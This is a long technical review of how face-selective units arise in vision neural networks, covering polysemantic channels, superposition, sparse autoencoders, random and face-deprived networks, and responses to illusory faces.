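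The index compares activations cell by cell, and a mirrored face activates cells on the other side of the grid, so this result doesn't show that conv5 keeps left and right faces apart. When Farzmahdi and colleagues flipped the grids as well as the pictures, the match improved with depth through the convolutional layers. Averaging each channel's final grid into one number gave an index about as high as that of the first fully connected layer. Many late convolutional channels, possibly including channel 151, must therefore respond to similar things in both views, at mirrored positions.

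In the fully connected layer, this tolerance of mirroring depends little on how the parts of a picture are arranged. The researchers kept the quarter of each picture that mattered most to the units, cut it into patches and shuffled them. Most of the similarity between the units' responses to left and right views remained. In that respect the units behave more like J than H, although the test doesn't show whether they would still respond more strongly to a shuffled face than to a clock.

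The tolerance can come from training a network to ignore mirroring, even on images without faces. Farzmahdi and colleagues trained a network on photographs of house numbers, and it responded very differently to left and right views of faces. When they mirrored half of the digits and kept the labels, so that a backwards 7 still counted as a 7, the network responded similarly to both views. It did not do so when they gave the mirrored digits separate labels.

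Channel 151 has few enough weights for a person to read, but it is hard to establish what the 192 conv4 channels that feed it respond to, because many may respond to more than one thing.

### One channel for cat faces and car fronts

Channel 55 of InceptionV1's mixed4e responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. The synthetic images for the channel contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, so Olah and colleagues conclude that it has no hidden common theme, such as a resemblance between headlights and eyes. The channel is therefore polysemantic, like the AlexNet channel that responded to dog faces and to flowers on a blanket. The channel that responds to dog heads facing either direction is different, because it detects two views of the same kind of thing.

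Polysemantic channels make circuits much harder to interpret. If a channel with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the weight between them represents 25 possible relationships. Polysemantic channels also complicate ablation, because removing a channel that responds to both cat faces and cars impairs the detection of both.

The car channel in mixed4c, which detects windows above wheels, responds to cars fairly cleanly. In the next block, the network spreads this information over several channels that respond mainly to dogs. These later channels therefore do not seem to be polysemantic merely because the network failed to separate cars from dogs.

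The proposed explanation is superposition. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) describes it as a hypothesised mechanism in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space. A layer with n channels has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. In the invented layer below, four units represent six features, and each feature activates two units.

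| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat face | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car front | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flower | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog face | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Human face | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Teapot | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Unit 1 responds to cat faces, car fronts and flowers, and each of the other units also responds to three unrelated things. The next layer can still detect a human face exactly by computing max(0, unit 2 + unit 4 − 1), which is 1 for a human face and 0 for each of the other five things. No single unit detects only human faces, but the layer represents them as a direction, the sum of units 2 and 4.

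The arrangement fails when features appear together. A human face behind a windscreen activates units 2 and 4, and the car front activates units 1 and 3. All four activations are then 1, so the same kind of sum gives 1 for all six features, including the absent teapot. Superposition therefore works best for things that seldom appear in the same receptive field, such as dogs and cars. Faces appear with clothes, instruments and vehicles in many ImageNet photographs, so mixing them with those things would cause more errors. This may be one reason a channel would respond mostly to faces, but nobody has shown that it explains channel 151.

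Superposition also adds a third possibility to the older dispute over single channels and random directions. In the hypothetical layer, the best directions are specific, non-random mixtures of units, so researchers need a way to find these mixtures.

### Recovering features with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train on the activations of a finished one. For the activations x of all the channels at one position, it learns the approximation

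x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where b is a constant, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is present. There are usually several times as many features as channels. In the common version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ(x)|

where x̂ is the approximation and λ sets the penalty for using features. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second favours explanations in which few features are active at once.

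In the invented layer, the autoencoder could represent the activations (0, 1, 0, 1) with a single feature for human faces. But it could represent (1, 1, 1, 1) with any of three pairs of features: a human face and a car front, a cat face and a teapot, or a dog face and a flower. These pairs are equally short explanations, so the activations alone are not enough to determine which is right.

In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) proved a general condition for exact recovery. Under their assumptions about how labels depend on the underlying features, those features can be recovered exactly from a trained classifier's activations if so few are present at once that no two possible combinations produce the same activations. The invented layer meets this condition for one feature at a time but not for two. They also proved that in a different setting, with exactly as many units as features,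 no negative activations and a preference for small activations, the best solution gives each feature its own unit. Both results describe idealised networks at their optimum, so they show how clean and mixed units could each arise, but not which to expect in AlexNet.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the five early layers that Olah and colleagues had catalogued. No known channel detected curves in certain orientations. The autoencoders revealed features for several of these orientations, which means the network had represented them across several channels. Someone searching for head detectors one channel at a time could likewise find the one for left-facing heads and miss the one for right-facing heads.

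Gorton also examined a mixed3b channel that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features: one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. With a larger penalty λ, the combined feature became weaker and the other two became stronger. The combined feature was therefore probably an error of the method, but the example shows that the features depend on a setting the researcher chooses. Another channel, for boundaries with fur on one side, split into a general boundary feature and one specific to fur.

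*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) found features in later blocks that closely resemble the dog-head circuit. Its autoencoders keep only the 32 strongest features at each position instead of using a sparsity penalty. In mixed4b, one feature responds to animals facing left and another to animals facing right. Both contribute to a mixed4c feature for animal faces, which contributes to mixed4d features for fluffy white dogs and for dogs' legs.

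This agrees with the earlier account, in which two directions feed one detector, but Bozoukov used a different method, removing a feature's activation and looking for the largest change in the next layer. It is only one example, and its labels are imprecise. Bozoukov describes the mixed4c feature as animal faces in one place and as animals near the bottom of the image in another. A label like that needs to be tested on annotated photographs, for example with the IoU measure from Network Dissection.

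Vision transformers have comparable features. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) hand-labelled about 6,600 sparse features from all the layers of three transformers. One feature, fairly early in a classifier, responds to the foreheads of many different animals. In blind ratings, both the researchers and 16 non-experts found the features easier to interpret than single units at every depth. Features in the middle layers, which respond to such things as the gap between two objects, were the hardest to interpret.

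Kim and colleagues also tested whether small sets of features account for the network's answers. The classifier's sparse features scored 94.1% and its single units 61.4%, averaged over sets of different sizes, where 100% means that the selected parts reproduce the whole class score. This is better evidence than interpretability ratings, because a feature can be easy to name and still not affect the answer. In *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) make it possible to test individual features by adjusting a feature's strength and observing the effect. A face feature that passed both this test and a test on labelled faces would be better supported as a detector than channel 151 currently is.

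The method also has other weaknesses. Many features in a large autoencoder may never become active. Kim and colleagues accepted autoencoders that missed up to 15% of the variation in a layer. Gorton at first trained on one branch of each mixed block, assuming that features would stay within a branch. Gorton then found that many are spread across several branches, so the first analysis would have missed a head feature of that kind.

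### Do the same features form in every network?

If head detectors form because detecting heads is useful, networks with different designs and starting weights should all develop them. Li and colleagues studied this idea in 2015 under the name "convergent learning", and Olah and colleagues call it universality. Earlier researchers had found highly correlated units in different networks, but correlation is weak evidence that two units detect the same feature. A fur channel and a dog-body channel would respond to many of the same photographs, as would a face channel and a collar channel.

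The evidence that different networks learn the same features is best for simple features. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG-19 and a ResNet, along with channels that respond to fine detail on one side and blur on the other. They called this evidence anecdotal. They also forced a network to contain 16 rotated copies of half its features, and it too developed channels for parted fur, although it classified images very badly. Kim and colleagues traced a curve feature in a transformer back through lines to colour contrasts, much like the sequence in InceptionV1. This is stronger evidence than matching responses alone, because the steps that lead to the feature also match.

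For more complex features, Zhou and Klindt compared units across VGG-19, a ResNet and two transformers. For each unit, they found the most strongly correlated unit in another network and used an automatic score to estimate how easy the unit is to interpret. In all twelve comparisons, units that were easier to interpret tended to have closer matches. Recordings from 58 and 110 cells in two macaques showed the same tendency, but the correlations were only about 0.15 and could easily be due to chance. Because units are matched by correlation, this method can't distinguish a face unit found in both networks from a face unit in one that matches a collar unit in the other.

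Researchers have found face or head channels in many networks, but they used different methods and standards, and their findings agree only on what the channels respond to. Nobody has yet compared the weights behind these channels to see whether the networks build them from simpler features in the same way.

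## 2021 to 2026: whether face units need training, or faces

Face units turn up in so many trained networks that training may not be what causes them. There are three possible answers to where the preference for faces comes from:

- The architecture is enough. Stacked filters, rectifiers and pooling make some units prefer faces even when every weight is random.
- Training on objects is enough. A network that has learned features from fur, wheels and clocks can combine them into a response to faces, even if no face ever appeared in its training images.
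- The training images must contain faces, though nobody needs to label them.

Le and colleagues' experiment with unlabelled video suggested that face units need training on faces, because their best neuron lost most of its advantage when they removed the frames containing faces. From 2021, researchers also removed faces from the training data of classifiers and tested untrained networks.

### How a localizer picks out units

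Most of these studies borrow a method from brain imaging that uses a localizer, a fixed set of pictures of, for example, faces, bodies, scenes and objects. A person looks at the pictures in a scanner, and researchers mark the places in the brain that respond more to faces than to any other category. They then study those places with different pictures, since a place could look face-selective only because of some peculiarity of the first set.

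In a network, the researcher records every unit's activation for every picture and compares faces with each other category in turn. A common measure is

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n + s₂²/n)

where m₁ and m₂ are the unit's mean activations for faces and for the other category, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations, and n is the number of pictures in each category. The unit is face-selective if t exceeds a chosen threshold in every comparison. Because n is in the formula, t shows how certain a difference is, not how large it is. With enough pictures, even a slight preference gives a high t.

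### Face units in random networks

In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (2021), Baek, Song and colleagues looked for face units in AlexNets with random weights. They drew the weights from a bell curve centred on zero, scaled so that signals keep roughly the same strength from layer to layer. They discarded the fully connected layers and treated each of conv5's 43,264 cells as a separate unit.

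Their grey pictures belonged to six categories: faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces, whose pieces were rearranged. Each category had 260 pictures, and the researchers used 200 of them to find face-selective units. Each object appeared on a background of visual noise, and the researchers matched brightness, contrast, size and position across the categories. A unit counted as face-selective if it responded more to faces than to each of the other categories at p < 0.001 on a rank-sum test, which compares the order of the activations instead of their averages. The researchers did not correct this threshold for the number of units tested.

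An average of 250 conv5 units per network passed, or 0.58% of the layer, with a standard deviation of 63 across 100 random networks. The share was 0.49% in conv3 but 0.05% in conv2 and 0.008% in conv1, so depth matters even without training. Varying the spread of the random weights from 5% to 200% of the standard value made little difference.

Most of the 250 units do respond more to these faces than to these other pictures, since luck in the choice of pictures would produce far fewer such units. If a unit's activation had nothing to do with the category, it would be higher for faces than for one particular category at this threshold with a probability of 0.0005 (half of 0.001, since the test also counts differences in the other direction). About 22 of the 43,264 units would then pass by chance, and fewer would pass against all five categories.

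A random filter will respond more to some sets of pictures than to others, whatever the pictures show, so a unit that prefers faces isn't necessarily a face detector. In the sample that Baek and colleagues analysed most closely, 465 units preferred faces, 772 horns, 107 flowers, 63 chairs and 7 hands. They also found units selective for 39 of ImageNet's thousand classes. A class tended to have more selective units if its images produced conv5 activations that were similar to each other and distinct from those of other classes (a correlation of 0.59). Baek and colleagues conclude that faces may not be special, and that face-selective units may arise because the layout of a face is simple. The same group's *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* extends the search to nine kinds of object, such as monitors, beds and chairs.

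### What the controls in random networks show

Baek and colleagues tested whether the units respond to whole faces or only to local parts. Scrambled faces activated the units less than intact faces did, and no more than other objects did. But scrambled faces were one of the categories used to select the units, so this result was largely guaranteed. "Texforms", which keep a face's texture but destroy its overall shape, are a better control, and they also produced weaker responses than intact faces.

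The researchers also moved, resized and rotated the pictures. Single units still responded more to faces than to other images over a fairly wide range of changes, similar to the range for face cells in monkeys. They responded less to upside-down faces. This inversion effect is less impressive than it sounds, because a unit chosen for responding strongly to upright faces will probably respond less to almost any altered version.

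Neighbouring units in a channel are 16 pixels apart, so if a face unit still prefers faces after a shift of that size, its neighbour should prefer faces in the original pictures. Tolerant face units should therefore come in clusters. Baek and colleagues instead report that units with the same filter differ in their selectivity, and that no particular filter produces most of the face units. The neighbours may fall just short of the threshold. Either way, the 250 face units average about one for each of conv5's 256 channels, and each channel has 169 positions. In channel 151, by contrast, the response moves across the grid with the face.

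Finally, Baek and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell faces from other pictures using only the conv5 activations. It did about as well with the 465 face units as with all 43,264 units, but it also detected faces successfully from units that preferred the other categories. A layer with random weights therefore contains enough information to separate these faces from these objects, and that information is not confined to the face units.

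### The same test with different pictures

Three later studies selected units with one set of pictures and tested them on others. Prince and colleagues applied their localizer to an AlexNet with random weights before they removed face units from their self-supervised network. In the AlexNet's first fully connected layer, 14.6% of units were selective for faces, scenes, bodies or words, compared with 35.7% after training. The preferences were also weaker, with an average t of 6.6 compared with 13.4. Only the trained network's units kept their preferences on a second set of pictures, which were in colour and showed more varied objects.

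Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, made this second step a condition for calling a unit selective. They picked candidate units that responded more to faces than to either objects or scenes (p < 0.001 for each comparison). Then they tested these units on two other collections, one of colour pictures on a white background and one of grey pictures on visual noise. They did this for eight ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet without labels and one with random weights.

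In the last stage of all eight trained networks, the candidates responded more to faces than to any other category in both collections. About 3.6% of the units at this stage were face-selective. Candidates in the untrained network and in the early layers of the trained networks did not keep their preference for faces on the new pictures. A preference that carries over therefore requires both training and enough depth in the network.

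Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) tested more kinds of untrained network in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*. They used AlexNet, two ResNets and a vision transformer, each with five sets of random weights, for a total of 20 networks. The localizer had 288 pictures each of faces, scenes, bodies, objects and written characters, and 144 scrambled pictures. To count as selective, a unit had to reach a t-value above 7 against every other category.

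None of the 20 untrained networks met this criterion across faces, bodies and scenes, while 35 trained networks had units that stayed selective on new pictures. In describing their method, however, Dipani and Ratan Murty write only that "several" untrained networks had no units above 7, so others may have had a few for some category. When they lowered the threshold to 3, they found selective units in the untrained networks, but these were not reliably selective on a separate set of 320 pictures. They conclude that training is essential, contrary to earlier claims.

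### Why the results for random networks differ

The thresholds account for part of the disagreement. Each sets a minimum preference for faces, which can be expressed as how often a random face activates the unit more than a random picture from another category does. A unit with no preference would score 50%. The figures for the t-tests assume that activations follow a bell curve.

| Study | Threshold | Pictures per category | Weakest preference that passes |
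|---|---|---|---|
| Baek and colleagues | p < 0.001 | 200 | 60% |
| Janini and Cichy | p < 0.001 | 150 | 61% |
| Dipani and Ratan Murty, strict | t > 7 | 288 | 66% |
| Dipani and Ratan Murty, loose | t > 3 | 288 | 57% |

A unit that Baek and colleagues would call "face-selective" can therefore still respond more strongly to the horn in 40 of 100 pairs of a face and a horn. Their threshold corresponds to a t of only about 3.3, so finding no units with a t above 7 doesn't contradict their result.

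Janini and Cichy used almost the same threshold for candidate units as Baek and colleagues, and they too found units in a random network that met it. The two studies differ on what happened when the pictures changed.

Baek and colleagues tested their face units on new faces from four sources, including photographs and computer-generated heads, and the units responded more to faces from every source than to other objects. But the researchers describe no new objects for this comparison. They had chosen the units partly for their weak responses to the old objects, so the comparison still favoured faces. They also tested their classifier on new pictures of every category, but these came from the same collection as the old ones, with the same kind of background and the same matching of size and position.

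A face preference can hold within one collection of pictures and fail outside it if it depends on how the pictures were made. For example, a random filter might respond to a pale rounded patch on a mid-grey background. Faces on grey noise would activate it more than chairs, but on a white background the same faces would be darker than their surroundings, and the preference could disappear or reverse. Nobody has shown that this feature is responsible.

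Using more pictures would not solve the problem alone, as a similar dispute about number units shows. *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Wu, 2020) starts from another group's report that 9.6% of units in one layer of an object classifier preferred a particular number of dots. That test used seven pictures for each combination of number and picture style. With 20 pictures the share fell to about 2%, and with 80 it fell to zero. With seven, a network with random weights had a larger share of number units than the trained one, at 12.8%.

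Zhang and Wu blame the small number of pictures compared with the layer's 37,632 units. But a number unit also had to show no significant effect of picture style. With more pictures, even a tiny effect of style becomes significant and disqualifies the unit, so the count of number units could fall for this reason alone. The test for face units has no such condition, so more pictures from the same collection would let weaker preferences pass and probably raise the count of face units. Pictures from a different collection, however, could expose a false face unit.

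The newer studies also have a weakness. Janini and Cichy, like Dipani and Ratan Murty, averaged the responses of all the selected units before testing them on new pictures. If only five of 250 units in a random network kept their preference for faces on the new pictures, the average would hide them. The results show that the selected units as a group are not reliably face-selective, which is enough to reject the claim that random networks contain hundreds of robust face units, but not to rule out a handful.

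### Removing faces from the training images

Even if training is necessary, the training images may not have to contain faces. *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network* describes the most thorough attempt to remove faces from the training images. The researchers ran face-detection software over ImageNet, and then two people checked the remaining images. The researchers discarded any image in which either person saw a human or other primate face, including upside-down or partial faces, cartoons and artworks. They also dropped every class with fewer than 640 images left. The final training set had 662,619 images, about half the original number.

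They trained an AlexNet on these images and compared it with a standard AlexNet trained on all of ImageNet. To find face channels, they used 204 object categories and one face category. They averaged each conv5 channel's activations over its grid and kept the channels with the highest average for faces. They then tested whether that average was higher than the second-highest category's, correcting for multiple comparisons.

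| | Trained without faces | Standard AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Face-selective channels, of 256 | 2 | 4 |
| Response to faces divided by response to the next category | 1.29 | 3.63 |
| Range of this ratio across the channels | 1.22–1.36 | 1.43–6.66 |
| Faces correctly told from objects by a new classifier (%) | 86.5 | 93.9 |

Five more networks trained without faces each had one or two face channels, again with weak preferences. All of these channels also responded more to faces than to tools in a set of localizer pictures.

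The number of face channels is weak evidence, because every channel responds most to some category. If these top categories were spread evenly over the 205, about 1.25 of the 256 channels (256/205) would respond most to faces. Some of those would fail the significance test, so one or two per network may be slightly more than expected by chance. The strength of the preference is more informative. The weakest face channel in the standard network had a higher ratio than the strongest one in the network trained without faces.

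The two most face-selective channels of the standard network responded more to upright faces than to the same faces upside down, while those of the network trained without faces showed no significant difference. A photograph with a face also activated about 16 fewer cells on average in the standard network's face channels than in the other network's, and a smaller part of the image drove the response. Training with faces seems to make the response more compact as well as stronger.

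The neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher reviewed an early version of *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network* for the journal eLife. She called the claim of face-selective channels overstated, since there were only two and the one shown was weak. She also pointed out that the training images still included cat and dog faces. A channel that learned to respond to the heads of ImageNet's many dogs could respond a little to human heads.

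A second reviewer noted that the test faces and objects came from different collections and might differ in resolution, contrast and background. The reviewer also objected that the researchers had downloaded the standard network instead of training it themselves. The two networks might therefore differ partly because they were trained differently, or because one had twice as many images.

To address the problem of animal faces, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*, also trained networks without any images of animals. They then froze each network except for its last layer, which they trained to tell faces from objects. Effects such as poorer recognition of upside-down faces persisted without the animals. But the last layer learned from about 12,900 photographs of faces, so the experiment shows that features learned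 from objects are good enough for recognising faces after training on examples of them. It does not show that face units form without such examples.

The evidence from brains is also mixed. Macaques whose keepers wore masks for the animals' first year developed brain areas for hands, bodies and scenes but not for faces, according to *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*. By contrast, *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* describes networks that learned to predict the activity of a human face area from pictures without faces and still preferred faces. However, these networks learned indirectly from experience with faces, because the activity came from people who had seen faces all their lives.

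### When training lowers the selectivity index

Baek and colleagues also trained AlexNets, on three sets of images. The first had 500 ImageNet classes in which they had found no recognisable faces. The second was ordinary ImageNet. The third was ImageNet with the face pictures from their own study added as a 1,001st class. They measured each face unit with a face-selectivity index:

FSI = (m₁ − m₂) / √((s₁² + s₂²)/2)

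where m₁ and s₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the unit's responses to faces, and m₂ and s₂ are those for all other pictures.

| Training | Face-selective units compared | Index compared with no training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,267 | |
| ImageNet classes without faces | 2,452 | Lower |
| Ordinary ImageNet | 3,561 | Lower |
| ImageNet plus a face class | 3,585 | Higher |

This seems at first to count against the idea that ordinary training produces face units. Ordinary ImageNet includes many faces, yet training on it lowered the index at least as clearly as training without faces did. The index rose only when the network had a class for faces, and the faces in that class came from the same study's pictures. The increase therefore shows the effect of rewarding face detection directly, whereas channel 151 formed without that reward.

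The fall need not contradict the ratio being far higher in the standard AlexNet than in the network trained without faces. The ratio and the index can give conflicting results for the same unit, because the index divides by the spread of the responses. In this invented example, the first unit responds to everything with almost the same strength, as units in random networks often do.

| | Mean for faces | Mean for other pictures | Standard deviations | FSI | Ratio |
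|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady unit | 10.5 | 10 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Variable unit | 4 | 1 | 4 and 2 | 0.95 | 4.00 |

The steady unit has the higher index, although it responds only 5% more to faces. The variable unit responds four times as strongly to faces on average, but its response varies a lot from face to face. If training turns steady units into variable ones, the index can fall while the ratio rises. The same problem limits what we can conclude from Baek and colleagues' finding that the average index of their random units did not differ significantly from that of 158 face cells in monkeys. A second test of the same data did find a difference in the distributions of index values.

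The studies also count different things. About 0.6% of single units in a random conv5 and 0.8% of whole channels in the network trained without faces passed their respective tests, but these percentages are not directly comparable. Suppose one unit in a channel responds twice as strongly to faces as to objects, and the other 168 respond equally to both. A search through single units would find the face unit. Averaged over the grid, the channel responds only 0.6% more to faces, so a search through whole channels would probably miss it.

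Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, measured how much the choice of test matters. They applied four common tests of face selectivity to a VGG-16 network trained to recognise both faces and objects. When they counted single units, up to 20% were face-selective by one test, but at most 3% by the other three. When they counted whole channels, a different test gave the highest share, up to 35%. In another network, the tests' rankings of units agreed less before training than after it, from the middle layers onwards. A count of face units in an untrained network is therefore especially sensitive to the choice of test.

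### An experiment that would decide it

To separate the three answers, a researcher would need to compare trained networks that differ only in their training images, along with untrained copies of the same network. One group would train on images without human or animal faces, and another on images in which faces are as common as in ordinary ImageNet. Both groups would have the same classes, with no face class, and the same number of images per class and training steps. Because the number of face units varied by about a quarter between Baek and colleagues' random networks, each condition would need at least ten copies.

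A researcher would select single units and whole channels using one collection of pictures, set a threshold for each, and test each separately on at least two other collections. The test collections should contain new objects, new faces in different positions, and the controls that a test of position needs, such as scrambled faces. Running the same search for horns, clocks and other categories whose members look alike would show how many selective channels to expect if faces are not special.

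The three answers predict different results. The table shows whether each predicts face channels that pass on all the collections.

| Network | Architecture is enough | Objects are enough | Faces are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Yes | No | No |
| Trained without any faces | Yes | Yes | No |
| Trained with unlabelled faces | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No study so far includes all of these comparisons. The results for untrained networks already make the first column unlikely. The second row is the most uncertain, because the networks closest to it had cats and dogs in their training images, and their face channels were weak.

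If training on faces matters, a fourth group of networks could show why. The researcher would paste faces into the training images equally often in every class, so a face would give no clue to the right answer. If training makes channels for whatever helps with the task, these networks should have no better face channels than those trained without faces. If they developed strong face channels, processing many faces would be enough to produce them, and Yosinski and colleagues' explanation for channel 151 would need to change.

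## 2023 to 2026: what face units respond to besides human faces

Channel 151 responded to a cat in front of a camera, which suggested that the channel detects the layout of a face, two eyes above a mouth, in any species. But a unit that detects round shapes, hair-like textures or animals would also have responded to the cat, because cat and human faces share these properties too.

Researchers can tell these explanations apart by using pictures that have some of the properties but not others. For each picture and property, the table shows whether a unit that depends only on that property should respond more to the picture than to an ordinary object.

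| Picture | Face layout | Fur or skin texture | Roundness | Any animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat's face | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Handbag with clasps that look like eyes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Line drawing of a face | Yes | No | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Round chair | No | No | Yes | No |
| Unrecognisable picture with an animal's texture | No | Yes | Perhaps | No |
| Animal without its head | No | Yes | Perhaps | Yes |

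Every column has the same entry for a cat's face, so a unit's response to one can't show which of the four explanations is correct. A real unit may also depend on several properties at once, and its responses then won't match any single column.

### Forty kinds of picture

Janini and Cichy made most of these comparisons in the eight ResNet-50s, trained without labels, in which they had found face-selective units. Their test set has 5,152 pictures of 40 kinds, and they averaged the activations of each network's face units over each kind. They also scanned 32 people's brains while they looked at the same pictures, and measured the response of the fusiform face area (FFA), a face-selective patch of human visual cortex.

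The animal faces belonged to birds, cats, dogs, fish, horses, pigs, rabbits and rodents, each cut out and placed on a grey background. The illusory faces were photographs of buildings, food and household objects in which people see a face. The "objects" in the first four rows below were photographs of the same kinds of object without an illusory face.

| Comparison | Result for the networks' face units |
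|---|---|
| Animal faces and objects | Stronger response to animal faces |
| Illusory faces and objects | Stronger response to illusory faces |
| Cartoon faces and objects | Cartoons stronger in one network, objects in four |
| Eyes alone and objects | Eyes stronger in four networks, objects in three |
| Round and angular objects | Round objects stronger in all eight |
| Curved and angular textures | Curved textures stronger in all eight |
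| Unrecognisable versions of animals and of objects | Stronger response to the animal versions |

The human FFA responded more to the first-named kind of picture in every row.

The response to illusory faces is evidence that the units don't respond only to fur or skin. The last three rows are equally good evidence that they don't respond only to the layout of a face, because a round chair has no eyes or mouth. The unrecognisable pictures are texforms, which keep some of the texture of the original. Janini and Cichy checked that people couldn't recognise them by asking at least nine people to name each one, and kept it only if at least 75% of the answers differed from one another. The units therefore responded to something in the texture of animals even when people couldn't tell that the picture came from an animal.

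The units also responded more to intact pictures of animals than to pictures of objects. The pictures show whole animals, so the units may be responding to the faces rather than to animals in general. Pictures of animals without heads would be a better test.

The cartoon faces are the cleanest test of layout in the set, and the networks mostly failed it. But the cartoons were black line drawings on grey, with no shading and hardly any texture, while ImageNet consists mainly of photographs. A unit that depends on the layout of a face could still respond weakly to such a drawing if the layers below it respond weakly to thin lines. Tests with shaded cartoons would help show whether the units ignore layout or respond weakly because of the drawing style.

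The results for animal and illusory faces may not hold in all eight networks. Janini and Cichy tested each network separately, then calculated the probability that so many would pass by chance. They report a probability below 0.0001 for both kinds of face, which by their formula requires only four of the eight networks to pass. For animal texforms compared with small-object texforms, the probability was 0.0004, which corresponds to three networks passing. Each result is also an average over a network's face units, so individual units may differ.

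### Shrinking the picture

Yosinski and colleagues had judged by eye that channel 151 tolerates changes in a face's size. Janini and Cichy measured size tolerance in their own face units by shrinking faces and objects to a third of their width and height and filling the rest of the picture with grey. The units still responded more to faces than to objects.

A unit can pass this test and still be a poor detector. Suppose its activation is 10 for a large face and 6 for a large object, but 5 for a small face and 2 for a small object. The face produces the stronger response at both sizes, but any threshold low enough to detect the small face also counts the large object as a face. On average, the activation differs more between sizes (4.5) than between faces and objects (3.5).

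Janini and Cichy also compared the effects of category and size in their networks. Category mattered more in four networks and size in one, with no significant difference in the other three. In the human FFA, category clearly mattered more. The networks' weaker tolerance to changes in size is unlikely to come from a lack of training on different sizes, because they were trained on crops covering from 8% to 100% of a photograph. The researchers suggest that the grey surroundings may have influenced the units, or that each unit depends on too small a part of the image.

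### The parts of an illusory face

An illusory face has no skin or fur, but it has parts that people see as facial features, such as knobs or holes that look like eyes. A unit might respond to those parts wherever they are. Sharma, Vinken and colleagues tested this in eight macaques in *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* (2024). They recorded from two regions of the inferior temporal cortex while the monkeys looked at 100 illusory faces and 100 matched objects.

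Recording sites that responded more to faces than to other things also tended to respond more to illusory faces than to matched objects. The correlation between the two preferences was 0.70 in one part of the cortex and 0.61 in the other. This resembles the result for the networks, but the preference for illusory faces remained when Sharma and colleagues cut each picture into quarters and shuffled them. The quarters containing the "eyes" accounted for most of this preference, even when the monkeys saw them alone.

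People behaved differently. Shuffling the quarters made it much harder for them to see a face, and their ratings of how facelike a picture looked explained only about 0% to 2% of the variation in the responses of face-selective sites. A picture that looks like a face to people can therefore activate a face cell for another reason. (Rearranging real faces had almost eliminated the response of the face cells that Desimone and colleagues recorded. Cutting a picture into only four pieces leaves each "eye" whole, which may be part of the difference.)

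Janini and Cichy's matched objects control for the kind of object, but not for its parts. Their networks' response to illusory faces is therefore better evidence that fur isn't needed than that the layout of the parts matters. Testing the networks on illusory faces with the parts shuffled would control for the parts themselves.

Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026), in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, show how much this control can matter. They tested whole networks instead of single units, asking six vision models whether an illusory face was human, animal, cartoon, alien or other. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, two models that answer questions about pictures, labelled 59% and 51% of the illusory faces human. When the researchers cut the faces into 64 tiles and shuffled the tiles, LLaVA-1.5's rate fell to 25%, but Qwen2-VL's rose to 59%. Qwen2-VL also labelled every patch of plain colour human.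 Without the controls, the two models would have seemed about equally sensitive to illusory faces.

### Which training makes illusory faces look like faces

Illusory faces can also help show what kind of training produces a broad response to faces. Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, trained five copies of VGG-16, each on a different task. One learned only to name objects, one only to identify people from their faces, and one to do both. Of the other two, one learned to name objects and put all faces in a single "face" class, and the other learned to identify people and put all objects in a single "object" class.

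The researchers showed each network 32 real faces, 32 illusory faces and 32 matched objects from an earlier brain-imaging study, *Rapid and dynamic processing of face pareidolia in the human brain*. They measured how similar each layer's activations were for every pair of pictures. In the network trained only to name objects, activations for illusory faces were closer to those for real faces than to those for matched objects through most of the layers, and became closer to those for objects only near the end. The networks trained to identify people but not to name objects hardly grouped illusory faces with real ones.

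Training a network to classify objects can therefore make a layer respond similarly to illusory and real faces, even without a class for faces. Object training seems to favour a broad response, while training to tell people apart seems to favour features specific to real faces. However, the sample of 32 illusory faces is small, and the comparison covers whole layers, so it doesn't show that any individual unit responds to both kinds of face.

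Gupta and Dobs also covered parts of the illusory faces to find which areas made the networks classify them as faces. In the network trained to identify people and name objects, 72% of the pixels in the "eyes" supported the face classification. In the network trained only on objects, 42% of the pixels in the "eyes" did, compared with 64% in the "mouth". The result for the object-trained network fits Janini and Cichy's finding that networks trained without face labels differ in how they respond to eyes alone, but it differs from the result for the monkey cells, for which the "eyes" mattered most.

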